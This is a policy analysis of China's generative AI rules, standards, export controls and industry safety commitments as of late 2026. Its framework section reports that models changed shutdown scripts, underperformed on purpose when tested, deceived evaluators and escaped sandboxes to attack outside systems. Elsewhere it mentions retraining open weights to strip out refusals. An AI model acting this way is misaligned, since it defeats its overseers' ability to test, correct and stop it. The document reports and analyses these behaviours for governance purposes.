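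The list appears to follow Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, respect the rights of others, and make their services more transparent, accurate and reliable. The list's five groups of risks match these five points almost exactly.

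Section 4 of TC260-003 tells providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the section sets no test for these risks. The safety assessment that a company submits covers only sections 5 to 8, so a company could complete its report without mentioning pathogens.

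That passage is missing from GB/T 45654-2025, which is newer and, unlike the earlier text, has the rank of a national standard. The newer text does not cover the subject, though the drafters may have thought it belonged in other documents.

The newer standard requires providers to audit their code, check models for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, and separate the systems used for training from those that serve users. These security measures mainly protect the model and its users from attackers, and don't test whether the model itself could carry out attacks.

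A translator's note in CSET's translation of the standard supports this reading. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The translation mostly uses "safety" because, according to the note, the standard mainly concerns preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Using a model to build a weapon would be deliberate abuse.

### Refusal and capability

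The Chinese tests record only whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, not whether it has the knowledge to help. A model with that knowledge may still refuse because its developer trained it to.

Suppose two models take the refusal test. The weaker one can give little help with virology, while the stronger one could guide a trained biologist through the hard parts of a dangerous experiment. Each refuses 290 of the 300 sampled questions, and both pass because the pass mark is 285.

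Their developers then publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the models to stop refusing, which Özcan and colleagues say takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. After such retraining, the stronger model can help with the experiment, though the weaker one still can't.

Conversely, a small model that answers every alarming question with nonsense would fail the refusal test, even though it poses almost no danger.

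In a capability test, testers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or try hard to get round its refusals, and set it realistic tasks. In cyber offence, the task might be to break into a practice network. In biology, testers might compare how far people get with the model and how far they get with a search engine. To test for loss of control, they might check whether the model can copy itself to another computer or evade monitoring. The developer can then compare the results with a threshold set in advance and decide whether to add protections or hold back the release.

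Neither TC260 text requires a test of this kind in biology, chemistry, cyber offence or autonomous action, though a developer may run one voluntarily. The suggested minimums leave 870 questions unallocated, and some of these could be about weapons, but the Chinese procedure would still record only how the model replied.

The rules on refusal may also discourage caution about questions that are not obviously dangerous. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, but "all other questions shall be answered". Someone planning an attack would probably avoid obviously extreme questions and ask a series of ordinary-looking ones about laboratory technique. Officials are unlikely to punish a company for declining to answer those, but the standard gives companies no reason to look for them.

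### Article 2 and its exemptions

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers using generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

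The exemption was deliberate. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) write in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the CAC added the explicit exclusion after public comments on its April 2023 draft. In their view, it greatly eased the compliance burden during model development and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally.

This boundary makes sense for a regulator worried about what the public reads, because text that never leaves a laboratory can't influence public opinion. But it is poorly suited to risks from catastrophic capabilities, because a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before the public has used it.

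The exemption has limits, because once a company offers a public service, Articles 7 and 8 also apply to how it developed the model. For instance, the company must have obtained its training data lawfully and must train and check the people who label it. Article 19 requires the company to explain its data and algorithms to inspectors on request. An inspector could learn a good deal about the model this way, but the article doesn't list dangerous abilities among the things the company must explain.

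### One model, four routes

Suppose a developer in Beijing trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The developer's legal duties depend on whether it offers the model as a chatbot in China, sells access abroad through an API, posts the weights on a foreign platform, or keeps the model for its own staff, even though the weights are the same in each case.

| Route | Interim Measures | Content tests and filing | Export rules | Required test of dangerous capabilities |
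|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in mainland China | Apply | Yes, if it can shape opinion or mobilise people | No | None |
| API sold only abroad | Don't apply | No | Depends on how the developer provides it | None |
| Weights on a foreign platform | Don't clearly apply to the upload | No | Probably | None |
| Use inside the developer | Exempt | No | Not while the technology stays in China | None |

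#### A chatbot in China

The developer has the most duties for the chatbot. It has to test the content, complete the filing, label synthetic images and video, handle complaints and cooperate with inspections. Under Article 14, a developer that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If the developer discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must act against that user, for example by suspending their service, and report that too.

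This provision is the closest the Interim Measures come to the incident reporting in Western frontier rules. It would cover a user caught planning a chemical attack with the chatbot's help, but would not obviously cover the theft of model weights or a model that deceives its own developer.

#### An API sold abroad

An API lets other companies' software send questions to a model and receive its answers. Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts this as providing a service, so the Measures apply to an API open to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to an API available only to foreign customers, because those customers are not part of that public.

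Export law has begun to cover part of this gap. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of AI technology and introduced an interim registration system that applied immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it abroad or putting it under a foreign owner's control.

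The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a covered model overseas would count as an export under the proposal. A Chinese company that used its own overseas servers might get an automatic licence. It is less clear whether it would count as an export if the developer kept the model on servers in China and foreign customers sent their questions there, because answering a question doesn't obviously transfer or license the technology.

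#### Weights on a foreign platform

Posting weights on a site such as Hugging Face doesn't by itself generate content for anyone in China. Özcan and colleagues are right that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models, but that is because a public service can be built on either. If another company in China downloads the weights and launches a public chatbot, that company becomes the provider under the Measures and has to meet its duties.

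TC260-003 gave developers an indirect reason to file open models, because it required other providers to build only on filed ones. GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't repeat this requirement.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how capable an open-weight Chinese model can be. The company released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent frontend coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China (2026). The export registration system began only three months after that release, and the proposed controls exclude technology that is already public.

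Developers will probably have to complete some paperwork for future open releases. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open-sourcing. The government plans to issue automatic licences for open-source exports, which would give officials notice of a release but little opportunity to examine the model first.

#### Use inside the developer

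Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts a model that the developer keeps for its own engineers. An ethics committee may have to review the project, but the Measures don't require the developer to tell anyone outside the company what the model can do. The EU rules have much the same gap, while California's cover internal use.

The Chinese duties are therefore heaviest for the chatbot, where the developer can still monitor users, correct the model and switch it off, and much lighter for published weights, where it loses all of these controls. Rules aimed at catastrophic capability would probably put the heavier duties on published weights, or at least require one test of the model before the developer chose any of the four routes.

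### Thresholds, safety frameworks and protection for staff

As of 4 December 2026, China's safety rules still have no compute threshold like those in the Western laws, and no capability threshold either. The proposed export controls do contain one. According to ChinaTalk, they would cover the core technology of a model that meets any of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, the same level as in California
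- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

The Straits Times describes a further condition for the larger models, that the developer trained them on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety.

The proposal shows that Chinese officials are willing to define a frontier model in law. But the definition would determine which models need an export licence, and the interim form covers matters such as the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy. ChinaTalk's account of the form does not mention results from tests of dangerous capabilities.

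The choice of threshold would also matter if China wrote a safety law. As of 20 October, the largest released Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore cover no released Chinese model, while the EU's lower threshold would cover at least the largest. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters.

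China also has no rule requiring a developer to publish a frontier safety framework. The Interim Measures and the TC260 texts require providers to tell the public about a service's intended users and uses, and the standards also require them to disclose its limitations. None of these texts requires a developer to set out in writing which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them.

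This could change. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said it was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. A commission official said developers and operators should actively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The official also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under looser rules. The article gives no text, threshold or date for these plans.

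The Interim Measures and the TC260 texts also don't protect staff from dismissal for warning officials about a model's dangers, and the published account of the November plans doesn't mention such protection. Articles 15 and 18 of the measures provide for complaints, but only from users and the public, and the complaint channels in the TC260 texts serve the same groups. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section either, so on this point China differs from California and Illinois more than from the West as a whole.

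### Could China copy the EU Code?

Some critics argue that Chinese regulators have the legal power to close these gaps. The regulators already impose content duties that are more detailed than anything in the Western frontier rules. If they can make a company test its chatbot against 31 risks, they could also make it write a safety framework and test whether the chatbot helps with biological weapons. They could use the EU's Code of Practice as a model.

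The legal texts support this argument. Article 16 of the Interim Measures requires departments to develop rules for different types and grades of AI service. Article 17 requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", so new provisions could add capability tests to the assessment. The CAC might therefore need no new statute for public services. Article 2 excludes models that a developer only publishes or uses internally, so the authorities would probably have to amend the measures or issue new ones to cover them.

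China's policy statements also point towards this kind of regulation. In 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The national emergency plan of the same year puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Requiring developers to test models before release would be an obvious way to get early warning. It might also help Chinese diplomacy by giving other governments more reason to trust Beijing's calls for cooperation on AI safety.

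The argument is less convincing about staff. The volume of filings shows administrative capacity, but an official who can judge an answer about Chinese history can't necessarily judge one about a virology experiment. Few people anywhere can design a good test of a model's virology skills, so China would probably have to rely on outside laboratories, as the EU Code does.

China hasn't copied the Code, possibly because officials have too few specialists, don't want to slow down Chinese companies, think those companies' models are not yet dangerous enough, or prefer to test in private. The legal texts can't show which explanation is right.

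Recent official work does not clearly address catastrophic capabilities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Neither is a catastrophic capability, although the benchmark may cover other subjects.

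### Replies to this view

Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that complying with content rules gives companies skills they can use against other risks. To comply, a company needs staff to write and mark the test questions, people who can retrain the model, and software that detects suspicious requests. A team that can stop a chatbot from promoting terrorism already has some of the skills needed to stop it from explaining how to make explosives.

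This reply is strongest for hosted services, because the developer controls the software around the model. It is weaker for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters. Filtering the training data may be an exception. Chinese companies already have to remove banned material before training, and they could use similar methods to remove dangerous biological material. A model that never learned this material is harder to misuse than one trained only to refuse, although a determined user with the weights could still try to teach it. But the rules currently direct companies to filter for listed content risks, which do not include dangerous scientific knowledge as such.

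Another reply is that the Chinese state doesn't need a specific rule to stop a dangerous model. Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security, and the authorities decide how broadly to read that phrase. They can reject a filing or suspend a service, and they have intervened in the AI industry on other grounds. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. A security review headed by the National Development and Reform Commission then led to the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk.

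Chinese officials also appear to take the larger risks seriously. The commerce ministry said its export proposal would help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic researchers have warned about, including loss of control.

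China could use these powers to act against a dangerous model, but officials can do so in time only if they know the model is dangerous. No Chinese rule requires the developer to find that out and tell them.

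## The view that China is building frontier-risk rules through standards

Other analysts accept that China has no such rule today but expect one to develop. In their account, Chinese officials first describe a risk in guidance, then technical committees write standards on it, and finally regulators require companies to follow them. The guidance has covered catastrophic risks since 2024, so these analysts think this process has already begun for those risks.

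Sheehan and Singer (2025) make this case most fully in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They compare TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both are voluntary guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster. In January 2025, four months after the first edition of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after releasing the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

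Ng describes a similar system in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, with policy layered from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. *AI Safety in China*, by Concordia's analysts, says Beijing prefers to add AI clauses to existing laws rather than pass a single AI law, which leaves much of the detail to standards.

This argument holds only if guidance gains legal force fairly regularly and the passages on catastrophic risk stay in the text when it does.

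### Three editions of the framework

TC260 released the first edition on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English version from SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. The second edition followed on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work each time. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres helped draft the third edition.

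The first edition treated loss of control as a future possibility. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that AI might one day obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 edition added a governance principle on preventing loss of control and the idea of a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer note that it also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

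By the third edition, TC260 was describing things that models had reportedly already done. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It gives three examples from industry reports:

- models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task
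- models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores

The escape from the test environment resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although TC260 names no company. In the preface, TC260 also sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and calls for vigilance because AI could advance beyond what humans can foresee and control.

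Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the first edition. The second edition went into more detail on weapons, explaining that models learn from broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some models also look up documents while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. TC260 warned that terrorists could use these abilities to design, make and use such weapons, in a passage quoted in People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in dual-use knowledge.

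One of TC260's remedies in 2025 was to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. This could make a model less useful to a terrorist, but it would not stop the model from looking up the same material later or show the developer how much help the model could still give. In the opening principles of the third edition, TC260 calls for work on widely agreed norms for catastrophic risks. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, finds that this edition includes all the catastrophic risks under debate in the United States and many others, such as threats to state ideology and cultural diversity.

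The third edition has a section on cyber offence, where TC260 warns that an attacker can now carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules may stop working. TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task may decide to break into a system without any human intending an attack, and may have the permissions to do so.

According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 edition contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that defects in an open model could spread to models built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of such defects. TC260 is more direct in the third edition, warning that others can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer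 cannot send a repair to every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust their safeguards.

The second edition also introduced risk grades based on an AI system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely. The third edition keeps these factors, and OhmyNews reports that it has five risk levels and leaves the details to rules for each industry. This grading suits applications better than new frontier models, because a developer can judge a model's intelligence before release but learns its use and scale only later, and may never know them for open weights. Western compute thresholds avoid this problem because they don't depend on use or scale.

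Observers also disagree about whether the framework is meant mainly for a domestic or a foreign audience. If TC260 wrote it mainly for foreign governments, it is weak evidence of coming rules. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that the main audience was domestic, partly because TC260 released the second edition at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. The third edition came out at the same annual event. But it appeared shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and the next day a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, cited it when asked about American warnings on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The framework is probably meant for both audiences.

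### The precedent of TC260-003

The chatbot filing tests show how a TC260 text can gain force in practice. The main dates are:

- August 2023: the Interim Measures take effect and require a security assessment of services that can shape public opinion, but set no pass marks
- February 2024: TC260 publishes TC260-003, a technical document with detailed tests and pass marks for that assessment
- 1 November 2025: GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard that builds on TC260-003, takes effect

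Companies therefore had detailed criteria within about six months of the measures. TC260-003 was not formally binding, but a company that wanted to launch a chatbot had to report in its filing how it measured up to the document. The text became a national standard about 20 months later. This timeline supports Sheehan and Singer's point about speed.

The order of events supports them less well. The binding rule came first, and the technical document filled in the details. Labelling followed a similar order. In January 2023, more than two years before the mandatory labelling standard took effect, the deep synthesis provisions already barred people from removing labels. Neither case shows guidance becoming a new legal duty. For catastrophic capabilities, China has no duty whose details a standard could fill in, unless regulators add tests for those capabilities to the security assessment for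 public services.

Some of the content, including TC260-003's passage on biological weapons and models that copy themselves, was also dropped as the text became a higher-ranking document. The third edition of the framework shows that TC260 is still interested in catastrophic risks.

### Later instruments and their legal force

Since September 2025, Chinese authorities have produced or started several other instruments related to frontier risks. Of these, only the export registration clearly binds companies now.

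| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 guidelines on emergency response | 22 September 2025 | Guidance | Grading and handling AI security incidents |
| Joint policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidelines | Control over agents, including "operational loss of control" |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | None yet; mandatory once in force | Safety of AI agents |
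| MIIT safety benchmark for large models | Work began in July 2026 | None by itself | Concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations |
| Export registration | 16 October 2026 | Binding | Transfers of listed technologies abroad |
| Export bans and licences | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Draft | The same technologies |
| General AI law | Expert drafts only | None | Duties across the whole AI industry |

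#### Emergency response

TC260's emergency response guidelines set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's analysts see them as a foundation for emergency response, but note that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. The Western laws specify which incidents a developer must report and by when. If China introduced a similar duty, it could use TC260's grading scale to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

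#### AI agents

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT jointly issued the agent policy. They ask developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. The Straits Times describes the policy as guidelines, while a longer version of the same Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also refers to rules. Even if the policy is binding, a duty to improve an ability is hard to enforce without a required level of performance.

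The mandatory standard would be a much larger step because companies would have to follow it by law. *The Standard* reports that drafting has begun, and Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. This drafting is the strongest evidence for the view that China is moving from guidance to binding rules on frontier risks.

The scope of the standard is less certain. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page research report on agents published by TC260. The report identifies 11 threats and deals mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

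The third edition of the framework has an appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews compares its approach to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when it is retired. China already has a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, but GB/Z documents give only technical guidance.

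A mandatory standard built on these texts could prevent some agents from escaping control, or limit the damage if they did. It would probably do little to stop a chatbot from helping a user with a biological weapon, because the chatbot would not need tools or system permissions to do so.

#### MIIT's benchmark

MIIT's benchmark matters less for now because nobody has to stop a release over a poor score. That would change if MIIT or the CAC required a minimum score.

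### Whether the export controls reach open weights

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the export controls of October 2026 under foreign trade law, not through TC260, which shows that China can regulate frontier models without first going through standards. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by a Beijing law firm, stresses that the bans and licensing rules were still in draft on 17 November, while the duty to register had applied since 16 October. The draft would prohibit exports of six AI technologies and restrict exports of 17 more.

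The controls would cover open weights but would rarely stop a developer from publishing them. The draft restricts the weights of any model that passes one of its thresholds for compute, size or ranking, so the developer would need a licence to publish them. However, the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases, so that exports can go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

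The ministry also says in its answers that letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting the technology, but the other ways of supplying the model would.

| Way of supplying a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
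| Publication of open weights | Automatic licence available |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Within the controls; no general promise of an automatic licence |

A developer could therefore face a harder procedure for giving its weights to one foreign company than for publishing them to everyone. This makes more sense as a way to protect commercial secrets while keeping Chinese open models popular abroad than as protection against misuse, because publication also reaches criminals and cannot be reversed. ChinaTalk classifies the frontier model controls as mainly protecting intellectual property and the controls on cyber capabilities as mainly protecting state security.

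An opinion article in the Indian Express, *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, goes further, arguing that the whole package is a tool of leverage. It notes that the list also covers chip design and large computing clusters, which in its view carry no risk of misuse. The commerce ministry instead cites the danger of AI writing malicious code to attack critical infrastructure and government systems.

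One part of the draft directly addresses dangerous capabilities. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* says the proposed bans include AI with high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. China does not license exports of prohibited technology, so an automatic licence would not help, and a developer whose model met these criteria might be unable to publish its weights at all. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that some of the bans depend on use against or within sensitive systems, such as critical infrastructure, so the item might not cover a general-purpose model that only has these abilities.

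Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so a developer that wants to publish a strong coding model has a reason to measure how well the model attacks computer systems. This is a partial exception to the lack of testing duties in Chinese law. It is narrow because the item does not cover help with biological or chemical weapons and would not affect a model that stays in China.

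The draft also shows how official thinking about open weights has changed during 2026. Before it appeared, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* discussed a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met leading developers to talk about limiting foreign access to their best models. The article argued that the lack of limits so far suggested officials were not worried enough about security to impose them. In October the ministry proposed a licence, but made it automatic for open releases. That leaves most of the decision to developers, and some have set their own conditions, as DeepSeek did in December (ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*).

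### A general AI law

A general AI law could require testing of frontier models, even those that developers don't offer to the public, but China has put off passing one. The legislative plans of May 2025 kept such a law on the agenda without making it a priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. AI legislation appears again in the 2026 work plan of the National People's Congress, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft exists.

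Chinese scholars have written drafts of their own. The Legal 500 describes one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, which proposes a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. Another draft, translated by CSET, would apply to the development of AI as well as its provision and use, and to activities abroad that affect China's national security or public interests.

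That scope would remove the main gap in the Interim Measures, which exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. But legislators can ignore these drafts, and a law that covers development might still contain no test for dangerous capabilities.

The government has recently shown more interest in legislation. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into a broader law, according to The Straits Times. The November statement by the National Development and Reform Commission, which promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, also suggested more interest in legislation. Neither statement included a date. Until there is a law, ministries can act through measures and mandatory standards, but each will probably cover only one part of the problem, as the rules for public services,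 agents and exports do.

### What officials have said

Senior officials now talk about loss of control in specific terms. The Standard reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and safety limits and attack real production systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) lists AI-related biological risk among the subjects the CAC raised around that time. These statements carry more weight than a diplomat's speech because the CAC runs the filing procedure and guides TC260's work on the framework.

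At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to excerpts in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 listed much the same measures two months later in the third edition of the framework. But in the same speech, Xi also called the present a rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. *Regulating Open Source*, a newsletter from the consultancy Trivium China, takes the speech to mean that China will keep supporting open models but may control their release more tightly.

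Chinese leaders generally present safety as a condition for fast development. At Davos in 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, compared AI development to driving on a motorway, where a driver needs working brakes before accelerating (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). He also said China would not engage in reckless international competition. But when American AI executives called for slower progress in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

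Some official concern is about foreign models. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That worry supports stronger cyber defences and perhaps limits on foreign systems, but it doesn't necessarily lead to safety tests for Chinese developers.

### The priority of loss of control

Official research institutions have not always treated loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

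The same think tank took cyber misuse more seriously. It tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Different parts of the Chinese state apparently had different concerns, since an official white paper on arms control from the same period discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but did not mention cyber misuse or other AI-related weapons risks.

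The low ranking is evidence against a settled plan to regulate catastrophic risk. A government that considers a danger unlikely will probably address it only through guidance and concentrate on rules for problems that already occur. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one participant said that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the leadership had not made up its mind about it.

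The ranking also predates the incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The problem was no longer confined to American models after Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August. Wang's warning and the third edition of the framework followed within weeks. Officials now have more reason to treat escape from human control as a present problem, at least for agents.

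Rules for open-weight releases may take longer. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects that officials would then close off access and not share what had happened.

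## What Chinese firms have promised, from the Seoul commitments to their own frameworks

Chinese law leaves developers largely free to decide whether to test for catastrophic capabilities and what to do with the results, but some have made promises about this. Three Chinese companies signed an international set of commitments in 2024 and 2025, 17 signed a domestic set in December 2024, and DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026.

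These promises differ in how much they constrain a company. A company can make a general promise to test for safety and still release almost any model. A promise to withhold any model that reaches a stated level of danger gives outsiders a specific standard to hold the company to.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, was the only Chinese one.

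The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), deals with severe risks from frontier models. Each signatory promises to:

- assess the risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give examples
- describe how it will keep risks within those thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased weights
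- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold

In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. A signatory might therefore have to abandon a model even before release, including during training.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies, which can include their home governments.

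The commitments are voluntary, and a signatory may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. They also define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that most of the promises don't yet apply to it. That argument is weaker for the framework, because its deadline applied whether or not the company had a frontier model.

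Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments shortly before the French summit. They were MiniMax, which develops language models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identifies them as MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic.

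None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of such documents.

| Chinese signatory | Joined | Framework published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | No |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No |

MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the summit opened, so they could hardly have met the deadline. Ten months later, METR's list still had no framework from either company, or from Zhipu, which had had a year and a half to produce one. It is unclear whether any of the three has published one in 2026.

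Some other signatories also missed the deadline. METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20. Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had none, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR lists separately. Still, most non-Chinese signatories had kept this promise, while none of the Chinese ones had.

These companies may be testing for severe risks privately even though they haven't published frameworks. But the commitments include publishing a framework so that outsiders know the thresholds before a model reaches them.

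DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI are not among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, which therefore covered only a small part of the Chinese frontier industry.

### The domestic commitments

More Chinese developers signed a domestic set of safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed the commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body linked to MIIT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and carry out safety research.

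In July 2025 the alliance followed this with a Commitments Framework that also covers frontier risk. The domestic promises are now closer in subject to the Seoul commitments, but they still lack the parts that would limit what a company can release.

| Promise | Seoul commitments | Domestic, December 2024 | Domestic, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address frontier risk | Yes | Research only | Yes |
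| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Yes | No | No |
| Stop if the company can't reduce the risk enough | Yes | No | No |

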